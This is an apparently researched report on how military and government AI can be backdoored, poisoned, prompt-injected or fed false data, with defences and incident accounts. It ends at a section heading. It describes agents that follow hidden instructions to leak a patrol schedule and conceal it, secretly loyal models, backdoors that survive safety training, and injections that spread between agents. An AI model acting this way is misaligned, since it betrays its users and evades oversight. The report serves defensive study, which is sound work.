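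In an exploratory test on overhead images, researchers looked for conditions that changed a clean classifier's error rate on military facilities. The error rate was much lower for places between 30 and 60 degrees east, a band that includes most of the Middle East, and performance also differed markedly on images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The researchers selected the largest effects from many possible bands and hours, and this exaggerates their size, but both were more than 14 standard deviations from zero, too large to be chance. An enemy who learned of such a weakness could exploit it without touching the model, perhaps by choosing where to build or when to move.

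A tool called Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes a model label trucks as tanks. Ex-Ray compares the model's internal activity on real trucks and tanks to find the features that separate them. If the pattern works through those same features, perhaps because it resembles a gun barrel, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this step improved one scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41 per cent. But an attacker could choose a trigger that resembles a natural feature, and a natural weakness may still need fixing.

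### From the leaderboard to a real inventory

Many detectors worked well only on the kind of models their developers had tuned them for. NIST took detectors from three image rounds and tested each on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on their own round but poorly on both others. Another team's became more general with each round, so improvement is possible. But later analysis found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to details of a model's training, such as how long it lasted and how fast the weights were adjusted. A buyer may not know these details, which an attacker can choose.

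Real inventories also contain far fewer backdoors than the programme's test sets. Suppose an army has 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, and a detector that catches 90 per cent of backdoors and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of clean models. It correctly flags 9 models and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 clean ones:

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{9}{9+99}\approx 8\%$$

If half the models had backdoors, as in TrojAI, 90 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A thousand models is a realistic number, since one Maven contractor says it has delivered 1,500.

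An alarm is therefore a reason to test a model further rather than discard it. The army could run quick weight analysis on every model and use trigger inversion only on the 108 it flags. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 8 backdoored and 10 clean models would remain flagged, and the army would have missed two of the ten backdoored models, one at each stage. In practice, the two tests may err on some of the same models, such as a clean model with a strong natural shortcut.

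No one knows what share of the models in use have backdoors. TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. That is mildly encouraging, but an intelligence service would be more likely to plant a backdoor in a particular army's model than in a public model that anyone can download and inspect.

### Why removal can't certify a clean model

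A model's owner can try to remove any backdoor without first establishing whether there is one. The usual methods are fine-tuning on trusted data, which may overwrite the backdoor, and pruning, which deletes neurons that seem to serve it. In Selective Amnesia, a more drastic method, the owner first retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels until it forgets both its real task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the real task with a small set of correctly labelled pictures. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger, and the method did better than earlier defences in its developers' tests on images and text.

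TrojAI scored removal with a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack that the treatment removed by the share of normal performance that survived:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a treatment cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 100 to 20 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, it reduces ASR by 80 per cent and keeps 90 per cent of the original accuracy. Its fidelity is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, although the trigger still works one time in five.

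In the image round, simple pruning left an attack success rate of 24 per cent and cut accuracy to 51 per cent on models that had been clean from the start. A method that checks and corrects the model's internal activity on each new picture left an attack success rate of 7 per cent, with 98 per cent accuracy on the clean models. But this method leaves the backdoor in the weights and has to run for as long as the model is in service.

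Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the entry with the highest fidelity scored 0.52 and still left an average attack success rate of 66 per cent. Another entry cut the rate to about 40 per cent, but its models then scored only 25 per cent on a four-option general knowledge test, no better than guessing.

Even a much better result would not show that the model has no backdoor, because calculating the fidelity score requires knowing the trigger. NIST could test whether the backdoors still worked because it had planted them, but an air force can test only the triggers it has found or guessed. A model that no longer reacts to a zigzag may still react to a circle. Safety training can also make a backdoor harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, a study that Reese and colleagues cite, training a language model on inputs designed to provoke its bad behaviour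 sometimes taught it to recognise its real trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better detectors may not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are computationally undetectable, meaning that any test would need an impractical amount of computing to find them.

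The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a hidden check to an ordinary classifier. If certain small details of the input form a valid signature, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it behaves normally. The attacker can slightly change almost any input so that it carries a signature. An inspector with black-box access would have to forge a signature to notice any difference, which the signature scheme is designed to prevent. The proof covers any classifier, but someone who examined the model's internals might well notice the part that checks signatures.

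The second construction resists white-box inspection, but only in models that first transform the input using a large set of random numbers and then learn how to combine the results. The attacker replaces the random numbers with others that look random but contain a secret pattern, and trains the rest of the model in the normal way. An inspector with the design, the weights and all the training data still can't detect the backdoor in any practical amount of time.

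The proof for one type of model assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for the other type assumes that nobody can efficiently find a fully connected group hidden in a large random network. Researchers widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either.

If their assumptions hold, the proofs rule out a general scanner that could certify any model as safe. They do not show that every backdoor is undetectable, and TrojAI's detectors caught many ordinary ones. The white-box result also does not cover the deep networks in a typical drone or chatbot. The proofs strengthen the case for removing backdoors, since a treatment that disrupts any backdoor could be useful even when no test can find one.

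### Models secretly loyal to one party

Most of the backdoors in TrojAI tied a trigger to a fixed error. A secret loyalty is broader, because the model serves the interests of a particular person, company or government whenever it gets a suitable opportunity. An assistant loyal to a foreign state might understate that state's troop movements in one report and recommend its suppliers in another, without needing a trigger word or repeating a set phrase. Trigger inversion would have no single pattern to search for, and weight analysis would need examples of similarly disloyal models.

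*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes what its researchers call the first deliberately built test models of this kind. The models' loyalties are narrow, so they fall between an ordinary backdoor and the flexible loyalty in the example. The researchers poisoned between 3.125 per cent (one example in 32) and 12.5 per cent of the training data, and tested whether monitoring the dataset would reveal the poison at those levels.

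The researchers then audited the models in five ways, giving the auditors different amounts of help. The most direct way was to ask the model about its loyalties. They also wrote the start of an answer and let the model finish it, which can get past a denial the model has learned to give. In two other audits, they had the model continue plain text as if it were not a chatbot and write the user's side of a conversation, since either might reveal material from its training. The fifth audit used Petri, a tool that tests models automatically.

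The narrow loyalties could escape these black-box audits. That is worrying for an agency that rents a commercial model, because it may have only black-box access. The supplier holds the weights, so it can also examine the model's internal activity. TrojAI's researchers found that simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity could detect backdoor behaviour, often best in the early and middle layers. How well they worked depended heavily on how the attacker had inserted the behaviour. Training them also requires examples of the behaviour, which an inspector looking for an unknown loyalty does not have.

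## How can hidden instructions hijack language models and agents in government use?

Indirect prompt injection works through the text a model reads and, unlike a backdoor, does not require anyone to tamper with the model itself.

Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares this with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a box on a web page, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one:

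$$p\big(\text{next token}\mid \underbrace{w_1,\dots,w_a}_{\text{developer's rules}},\ \underbrace{w_{a+1},\dots,w_b}_{\text{analyst's request}},\ \underbrace{w_{b+1},\dots,w_n}_{\text{captured document}}\big)$$

Developers put markers between their instructions and the document, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples to give some parts more weight than others. An instruction in the document can therefore change the model's prediction. David C thinks that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

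### One captured file among 300

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to summarise 300 captured files about enemy supply routes. The agent can search the analyst's folders and send messages. One file has a paragraph in white letters on a white page, telling any AI that reads it to send the latest patrol schedule to a certain address and to leave one bridge out of its summary.

The software that extracts the file's text ignores colour, so the hidden paragraph looks to the model like the rest of the file. If the model follows the paragraph's instructions, it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and specifies how to use it. Ordinary software carries out the call, finds the schedule and adds it to the sequence of tokens. A second tool call sends the schedule to the enemy. The model then writes a fluent summary that mentions neither the bridge nor the message.

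The agency has several chances to stop the leak. A filter could remove the paragraph, or the model could ignore it. The software that carries out tool calls could reject requests to send files to an unknown address, and the network could block the message. The false summary is harder to stop because it needs no tool call. If the paragraph gets past the filter and the model, someone has to read the original files to notice the missing bridge, which is the work the analyst used the agent to avoid.

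Researchers have used hidden instructions to make commercial products leak data. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* relays a report of an experiment in which ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account.

### Jailbreaks, memory and spread between agents

Wang and Luan define a jailbreak as an input designed to bypass a model's safety mechanisms so that it ignores its restrictions. In a direct jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so an agency that logs what its staff type can trace the attack to the person responsible. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, so the same log would identify an innocent user, for example an analyst who asked for a summary.

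Some agents also save notes or settings for later sessions, and an attacker can try to plant an instruction there. If the captured file gets the agent to save a rule that the bridge is unimportant, the agent may leave the bridge out of next month's report as well, even if every new file is genuine. Deleting the captured file would not remove the rule. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security company Check Point that attackers have begun planting configuration files that agents load and trust in every session. Check Point also reported that detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of the prompts it observed. The company sells protection against such attacks, and some of the detections may be false alarms or tests.

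An injection can also spread if one agent's output is another's input. Suppose $n$ other agents read each hijacked agent's report, and each reader has a probability $p$ of following the instruction and copying it into its own report. On average, each hijacked agent then hijacks $np$ more, and the injection keeps spreading only if

$$np>1$$

With a 1 per cent chance per reader, each report would need more than 100 readers, while at 20 per cent six would be enough. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warns in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that such a compromise could move through connected federal systems faster than people could interrupt it. The paper cites a news report of agents injecting instructions into one another, but gives no measured rate of spread and no case of a hijacked federal agent.

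### How often injections succeed

In late 2025, Gray Swan, an American AI security company, ran a large public contest with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers to test AI agents against indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5 per cent. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

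In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply met the criterion in about half of those. Opus 4.5 took the action far less often, and its reply met the criterion in about a quarter of those cases. The headline success rates therefore understate how often agents did something harmful. A leaked patrol schedule, for example, would do the same damage even if the agent told the user it had sent it.

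Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to find this out or guess. Most of the models also ran with reasoning mode off, which may have made them easier to attack. But the rates are averages over hundreds of people with different levels of skill, and many of the successful attacks came from a small number of people, like those an intelligence service would employ.

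Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time when the researchers tried them on each of the other models in the contest. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an army uses could therefore practise on the most resistant public one. One template, which presented the task as a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

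Gray Swan has repeated the contest with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests, includes results on 1,130 attacks from an earlier rerun. A single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time on Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0 and 20.0 per cent. Among models not made by Anthropic, Meta's Muse Spark did best, with a 15-attempt rate of 16.5 per cent.

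Anthropic produced these figures about its own models and its competitors'. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included some, so this difference would not favor Claude. But Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their own models, so a model's good score may come partly from training on similar attacks.

GenAI.mil offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, but not Claude. In spring 2026, buyers had less published evidence of how well Gemini and ChatGPT resist prompt injection than they had for Claude. The technology news site VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents and found that OpenAI had published one score for GPT-5.5, on known attacks, and that Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

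### Why 1 per cent is not a small number

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k=1-(1-p)^k$$

An enemy who expects to lose a headquarters could put a different hidden paragraph in each of 100 files. If each paragraph independently has a 1 per cent chance of working ($p=0.01$, $k=100$), the chance that at least one works is $1-0.99^{100}\approx 63$ per cent.

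Real attempts are not independent, so the chance rises more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares measured rates with the formula's predictions. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the others from Anthropic's system card.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
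|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks, November 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Same test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, February 2026 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, contest attacks, July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, contest attacks, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

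The gap arises because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10 per cent of the time in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine. The average success rate is 1 per cent. If every scenario had that rate, 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. In a randomly chosen scenario, the chance is only about 10 per cent, because the attacker can succeed only in the weak scenario, where at least one of the 100 attempts will almost certainly work.

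Something similar happened when Anthropic tested Opus 5 on coding tasks with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 27 scenarios would be expected to have at least one success, but only 13 did. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable a particular agent is. To find out whether its own agent is one of the weak ones, an army has to test that agent on its own task, with many attempts.

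Attackers' success against Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the task. In the graphical interface, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded at least once 78.6 per cent of the time, but in one restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

### An intrusion detector that consults poisoned records

Attackers can also target the defender's own security software. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses a language model to classify network connections. The detector turns each connection into a text description and searches a knowledge base of 2,000 labelled records for the five most similar. The model uses these records to decide whether the connection is harmless or one of nine kinds of attack. Such a knowledge base might take in reports from outside companies or partner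 agencies, and an attacker could slip records into those reports.

The researchers first copied records of real attacks, relabelled the copies "benign" and added them to the knowledge base. When a similar attack arrived, the search was likely to return these false records, and so mislead the model. The researchers measured the damage by the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that were right. Averaged over the ten categories, a perfect detector would score 1. The detector scored 0.270 with a clean knowledge base and 0.167 after the researchers added false records equal to 30 per cent of the knowledge base. Adding one or two false records had no effect, whereas some attacks on other kinds of knowledge base need only a single document.

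They then added an instruction to one of the retrieved records. When the model received only that record, the instruction changed its answer 35 to 55 per cent of the time, depending on the wording. When the model also received four clean records, the rate fell to between 0.6 and 2.4 per cent. That is a large benefit from a simple change, but the researchers didn't test what happens when an attacker has altered several of the five records.

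The researchers' own defence did little. It moves suspicious records down the list, mainly by checking whether each record resembles others with the same label. It helped slightly at 1 per cent poisoning, but from 5 per cent upwards the defended detector scored no better than the undefended one. At 30 per cent it scored 0.154, compared with 0.167 without the defence. Reordering could not help when the model received only one record.

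The detector was also weak before anyone attacked it. XGBoost, a conventional program that learns from numerical measurements, scored 0.678 on the same connections. It can't follow written instructions and has no knowledge base to poison while it runs, although an attacker could still corrupt its training data. Apurba and colleagues recommend putting the language model behind a conventional detector, where it could explain alerts to analysts. However, a false explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real intrusion.

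### What each defence guarantees

For the agent with 300 captured files, the main defences differ in what they can rule out.

| Defence | What it guarantees | The leaked schedule | The false summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank instructions | Nothing | Less likely | Less likely |
| Input filter | Nothing | Less likely | Less likely |
| Least privilege | The agent can't use tools or files it doesn't have | Ruled out if it can't open the schedule or can't send anything | No protection |
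| Separating reading from acting | Captured text can't choose an action, if the separation is strict | Ruled out | No protection |
| Human approval | No action without someone's consent | Stopped if that person notices | Little protection |

Developers train models to give their own rules and the user's request priority over anything in a document that looks like an instruction. Models have become much better at resisting hidden instructions, though the exact cause is uncertain. In Anthropic's coding test, attackers succeeded in 7.03 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56 per cent against Opus 5. But resistance in one setting may not carry over to another. Claude Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in that test, at 0.45 per cent, yet attackers who targeted it through a web browser succeeded in 29.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 3.70 per cent for Opus 5.

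This training can also make a model worse at following legitimate instructions. *PromptArmor* (2025) left out SecAlign, a method that trains models to resist injection, because models trained with it did poorly on ordinary tasks even without an attack.

*PromptArmor* instead uses a second language model as a filter. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Attacks succeeded 54.53 per cent of the time without a defence, but none succeeded when GPT-4.1 filtered the text first. However, these attacks were prepared in advance, and a real attacker can adjust to the filter.

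*AutoDojo* (2026) tests filters with attacks that adapt. A filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10 per cent to zero, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. An analyst who lost almost 40 per cent of the agent's useful work would probably try to turn the filter off.

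The same research found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9 per cent when the user specified the task fully. A request such as "read these files and do whatever is needed" is therefore riskier than "list the bridges in these files".

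Several filters together can work better than one. In Anthropic's browser test, one filter checked what came into Opus 5 and another checked the actions it proposed. None of the ten attempts in each of the 129 scenarios succeeded. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, attackers might still be able to break up to 2.3 per cent of real scenarios. In the coding test, the filter on incoming content alone cut the number of scenarios in which an attack on Opus 5 succeeded from 13 to 4. For Mythos 5, the same filter barely changed the success rate per attempt, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from 8 to 11.

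Least privilege doesn't depend on whether the model recognises an attack. David C endorses the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading files captured from an enemy would then have no privileges, because the enemy has none. It could write a summary but couldn't search the analyst's folders or send a message. Rudolf Rojas, a security official at the US Department of Agriculture, objects to agents inheriting even their own user's access, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*.

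Some tasks require an agent both to read untrusted text and to act. Engineers can split such an agent into a reader without tools that handles the text and an actor with tools that never sees it. If nothing passes from the reader to the actor, hidden text can't affect what the actor does, but this separation can also make the system useless. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes software bugs but isn't allowed to see the list of bugs, because strangers can write to it.

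The researchers' solution is to let the reader pass only certain types of data to the actor. For the captured files, these might be a date, a number of trucks, or one of eight road names. A choice from eight names carries three bits of information, too little to hold an instruction to send the patrol schedule. The reader can still pass on the wrong road, so the actor may take a permitted action based on false information.

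Looser separation gives weaker protection. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), a reading agent passed structured summaries to an acting agent, and 63.7 per cent of the injections leaked into the summaries. The format was meant to stop the acting agent from following them, but an analyst reading the same summaries would still see the attacker's content. *Twin Agent* (2026) lets the reading agent pass short hints after a detector has screened them. Its developers call the design secure, but they assume that a short injection can't both evade the detector and manipulate the acting agent. Current attacks tend to be long, but attackers have had little reason to shorten them.

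How well human approval guards against serious harmful actions depends on what the person sees. SmarterArticles describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a malicious tool altered how an agent used a legitimate WhatsApp tool, causing the agent to send the user's message history to an attacker. The user had already approved the legitimate tool, so asking for approval of the malicious one would not have helped. Approval also takes time. At the October 2026 meeting that MeriTalk covered, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection wanted a human to always be involved, while Rojas doubted that agencies had enough staff to involve one at every step.

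An agency could ask an analyst for approval only when an agent is about to send, delete or change something, and show the analyst the exact file and recipient. David C points out that attackers usually need several tries, so a series of failed tool calls in the logs may reveal an attack before one succeeds.

### What a classified network changes

On a classified network, an agent normally can't send the patrol schedule to an address on the internet. The attacker also gets no feedback from inside the network. Contestants in Gray Swan's arena saw how the agent replied and changed their next attempt, but someone who leaves a doctored laptop in an abandoned headquarters may never learn whether an AI read it. An attacker can still practise on a public version of the model beforehand, and the contest suggests attacks that work on one model often work on others.

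Intelligence staff copy captured files, intercepted messages and foreign websites onto classified systems to study them, so the network doesn't keep out the hostile text. A virus scan would not stop the hidden paragraph, which is only text. The agent can then leave out the bridge as easily as on an open network.

Information can also leak within the network. An agent with access to both a secret source's name and a report meant for allies might copy the name into the report. The name would not have left the network yet, but many more people could read it, and any of them might be working for the enemy. Limiting the agent to files that every reader of its report may see would prevent this. But it would also stop the agent from combining secret and less secret material, which is often why an analyst wants to use an agent.

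Checking a few of the original files offers little protection against a false summary. If only one of the 300 files mentions the bridge and the analyst reads ten at random, the chance of finding it is about 3 per cent.

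## Can false reports and signals mislead AI that supports military decisions?

The captured files in the last example could mislead an agent even if they contained no hidden instructions. Suppose the enemy leaves behind a convincing order that puts a supply depot in the wrong village. A model working as designed will summarize the order accurately and repeat the false location. A filter that looks for hidden instructions will not catch the error because the order contains none.

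### From raw data to a recommendation

Decision-support systems are exposed to this kind of deception because they combine more sources than an analyst has time to check. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, which takes in data from satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking broadcasts and social media. Some of its models find objects in pictures, and others pull names and places out of text. Users can set rules for automatic alerts and ask questions in plain English. Much of this description comes from Palantir itself, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without checking it.

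Suppose a similar system watches for ships that smuggle missile parts. False information can enter at every stage:

| Stage | What happens | How false information can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites and radar record ships | Decoys, false position signals |
| Intercepts | Antennas pick up radio and phone calls | A conversation staged for the listener |
| Commercial and open data | The system collects cargo records, news and social media posts | Forged documents, fake accounts, synthetic pictures |
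| Extraction | Models turn each item into a statement, such as "ship A loaded crates on Monday" | Mistranslation, misidentified objects |
| Matching | Software links statements about the same ship | One ship broadcasting another's identity |
| Scoring and drafting | The system estimates how likely smuggling is and writes a recommendation | Copies counted as separate evidence, doubts left out of the text |

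The enemy doesn't need access to the system in the first three stages. The errors in the last three can happen without an enemy, but an enemy who knows about them can exploit them.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical system that combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite pictures of concealed vehicles, and posts by civilians who have noticed unusual military movements. It gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An enemy could fake all three kinds of evidence for one site with a scripted radio call, some badly hidden dummy vehicles and a few social media accounts. The system would then give the false target a higher confidence level than a real one that appeared only in satellite pictures.

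Adding data sources can make a system more useful but also easier to deceive. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* makes this point about combining military intelligence with commercial and open data. It warns that corrupting those data could also harm civilians who rely on them.

### False positions and false pictures

Large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. The standard messages carry no digital signature, so a receiver can't verify who sent them. Someone can transmit messages in another ship's name, or send invented ones to the websites that collect AIS data.

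*Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified Near Russian Black Sea Naval Base* (Sutton, 2021) describes false tracking data for the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen. On the night of 18 June 2021, the data showed them sailing from Odesa to within about two nautical miles of the harbour at Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Live webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. Nobody has publicly established who created the false tracks. A system that used this data to flag NATO warships near Sevastopol would have raised a false alert even if it had applied its rule correctly.

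A ship can also broadcast a false position in good faith if someone has deceived its satellite-navigation receiver. The receiver works out its distance from each satellite from how long the signal took to arrive:

$$\text{distance}=c\,(t_{\text{received}}-t_{\text{sent}})$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, so an error of one millionth of a second changes the distance by about 300 metres. The real signals are very faint when they reach the ground. A spoofer transmits stronger imitations with slightly wrong timing, and the receiver calculates a consistent but false position. Jamming instead drowns out the signals and leaves the receiver with no position, so the crew at least knows something is wrong.

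In June 2017, a ship's master near the Russian port of Novorossiysk found that his GPS receiver placed the ship at an airport more than 30 kilometres away. Hambling (2017) reported in *Ships fooled in GPS spoofing attack suggest Russian cyberweapon* that at least 20 ships nearby had the same problem. An analyst would easily notice 20 ships at an airport, but a two-kilometre shift across a maritime border would be much harder to spot.

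Synthetic pictures can make a false report look confirmed. On 22 May 2023, a picture that was probably AI-generated appeared on social media, showing black smoke beside the Pentagon. Accounts with verification badges shared it, and the main US share index briefly fell by about 0.3 per cent before the local fire department said there had been no explosion. People near the Pentagon could quickly see that the picture was false, but a picture of a remote airfield may take hours to check. Satellite pictures can be faked too. In *Deep fake geography?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to produce fake satellite pictures that gave a Tacoma neighbourhood the look of Seattle or Beijing.

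### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging app Telegram, with automatic translation into dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign information operations, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites are awkward to use and few people visit them, researchers suggested that the network targeted the programs that collect text for AI models, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

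The best-known audit came in March 2025 from NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and sells its data to AI developers. Its staff tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, presenting each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claim in about 33 per cent of the 450 answers, gave no useful answer in 18 per cent and refuted it in 48 per cent. Seven of the ten linked to the network's articles. ExecutiveGov says that follow-up research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab also found popular chatbots citing the network's sites.

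Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested the grooming explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok and examined 416 answers. Only 5 per cent repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to the Pravda network, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. Most of these references came in answers to narrow questions on which reputable outlets had published little. The researchers call these gaps data voids and concluded that the chatbots were probably using whatever material was available there. They found little evidence of successful grooming.

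Much of the difference between 33 and 5 per cent may come from the questions asked. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already promoting, and two-thirds of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. This is a reasonable stress test, but it is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user sees. The study by Alyukov and colleagues is closer to ordinary use, but it is small. Neither study examined what the models had learned in training. A chatbot that searches the web can cite a Pravda article it was never trained on, so a citation alone is weak evidence of poisoned training data.

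Later audits found that chatbots were still repeating false claims. NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 chatbots on claims that spread in June 2025, including claims about the war between Israel and Iran. In 330 tests, the chatbots gave false information in 28.49 per cent, gave no response in 11.51 per cent and refuted the claim in 60 per cent. They most often repeated the false claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, 35 per cent of responses contained false information, up from 18 per cent a year earlier, while the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. Chatbots that had once declined to discuss recent news now searched the web for it and sometimes found bad sources. These audits covered false claims in general, so they cannot show whether the Pravda network became more effective.

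In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research group, published *Talking Points*, an audit of how four chatbots answered 300 questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine. About 18 per cent of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share was about 11 per cent for neutral questions and 24 per cent for questions that asked for material to support a pro-Russian view. An answer can cite such a source to refute it, so these figures don't measure how many answers were false.

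These audits all tested models that developers have since replaced. They show that chatbots sometimes repeated the network's claims, but not that the network had changed what the models learned. The data-void explanation is only mildly reassuring for an intelligence agency, because analysts often ask about minor roads or obscure shipping companies, and an enemy who invents an event involving one of them may be the only one to write about it.

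### The Chinese ship that the US nearly boarded

A decision-support system can also produce a dangerous falsehood without interference from an enemy. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) says that an intelligence report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

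According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's report, an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, found the error and cancelled the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

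CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, which had supplied the information about the cargo, did not respond to CNN. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that an enemy planted false data. The sources describe a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot produced a plausible but false statement.

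The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Officers are used to trusting reports in the standard format, and a chatbot can put a guess into that format as easily as a checked fact. Ynetnews also reports officials' complaints that there is no single set of rules for how staff must verify AI-generated information before an operation. One source told CNN that this was not an isolated case.

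Three Democratic senators have asked for an investigation into the ship incident and into reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish either failure. Two House Democrats have since cited a strike on an Iranian elementary school, apparently the same one, as an example of AI misuse. They say it killed 123 children, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. If the reports about outdated data are right, the data was once accurate and became wrong when the site changed.

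### Why three reports may be worth only one

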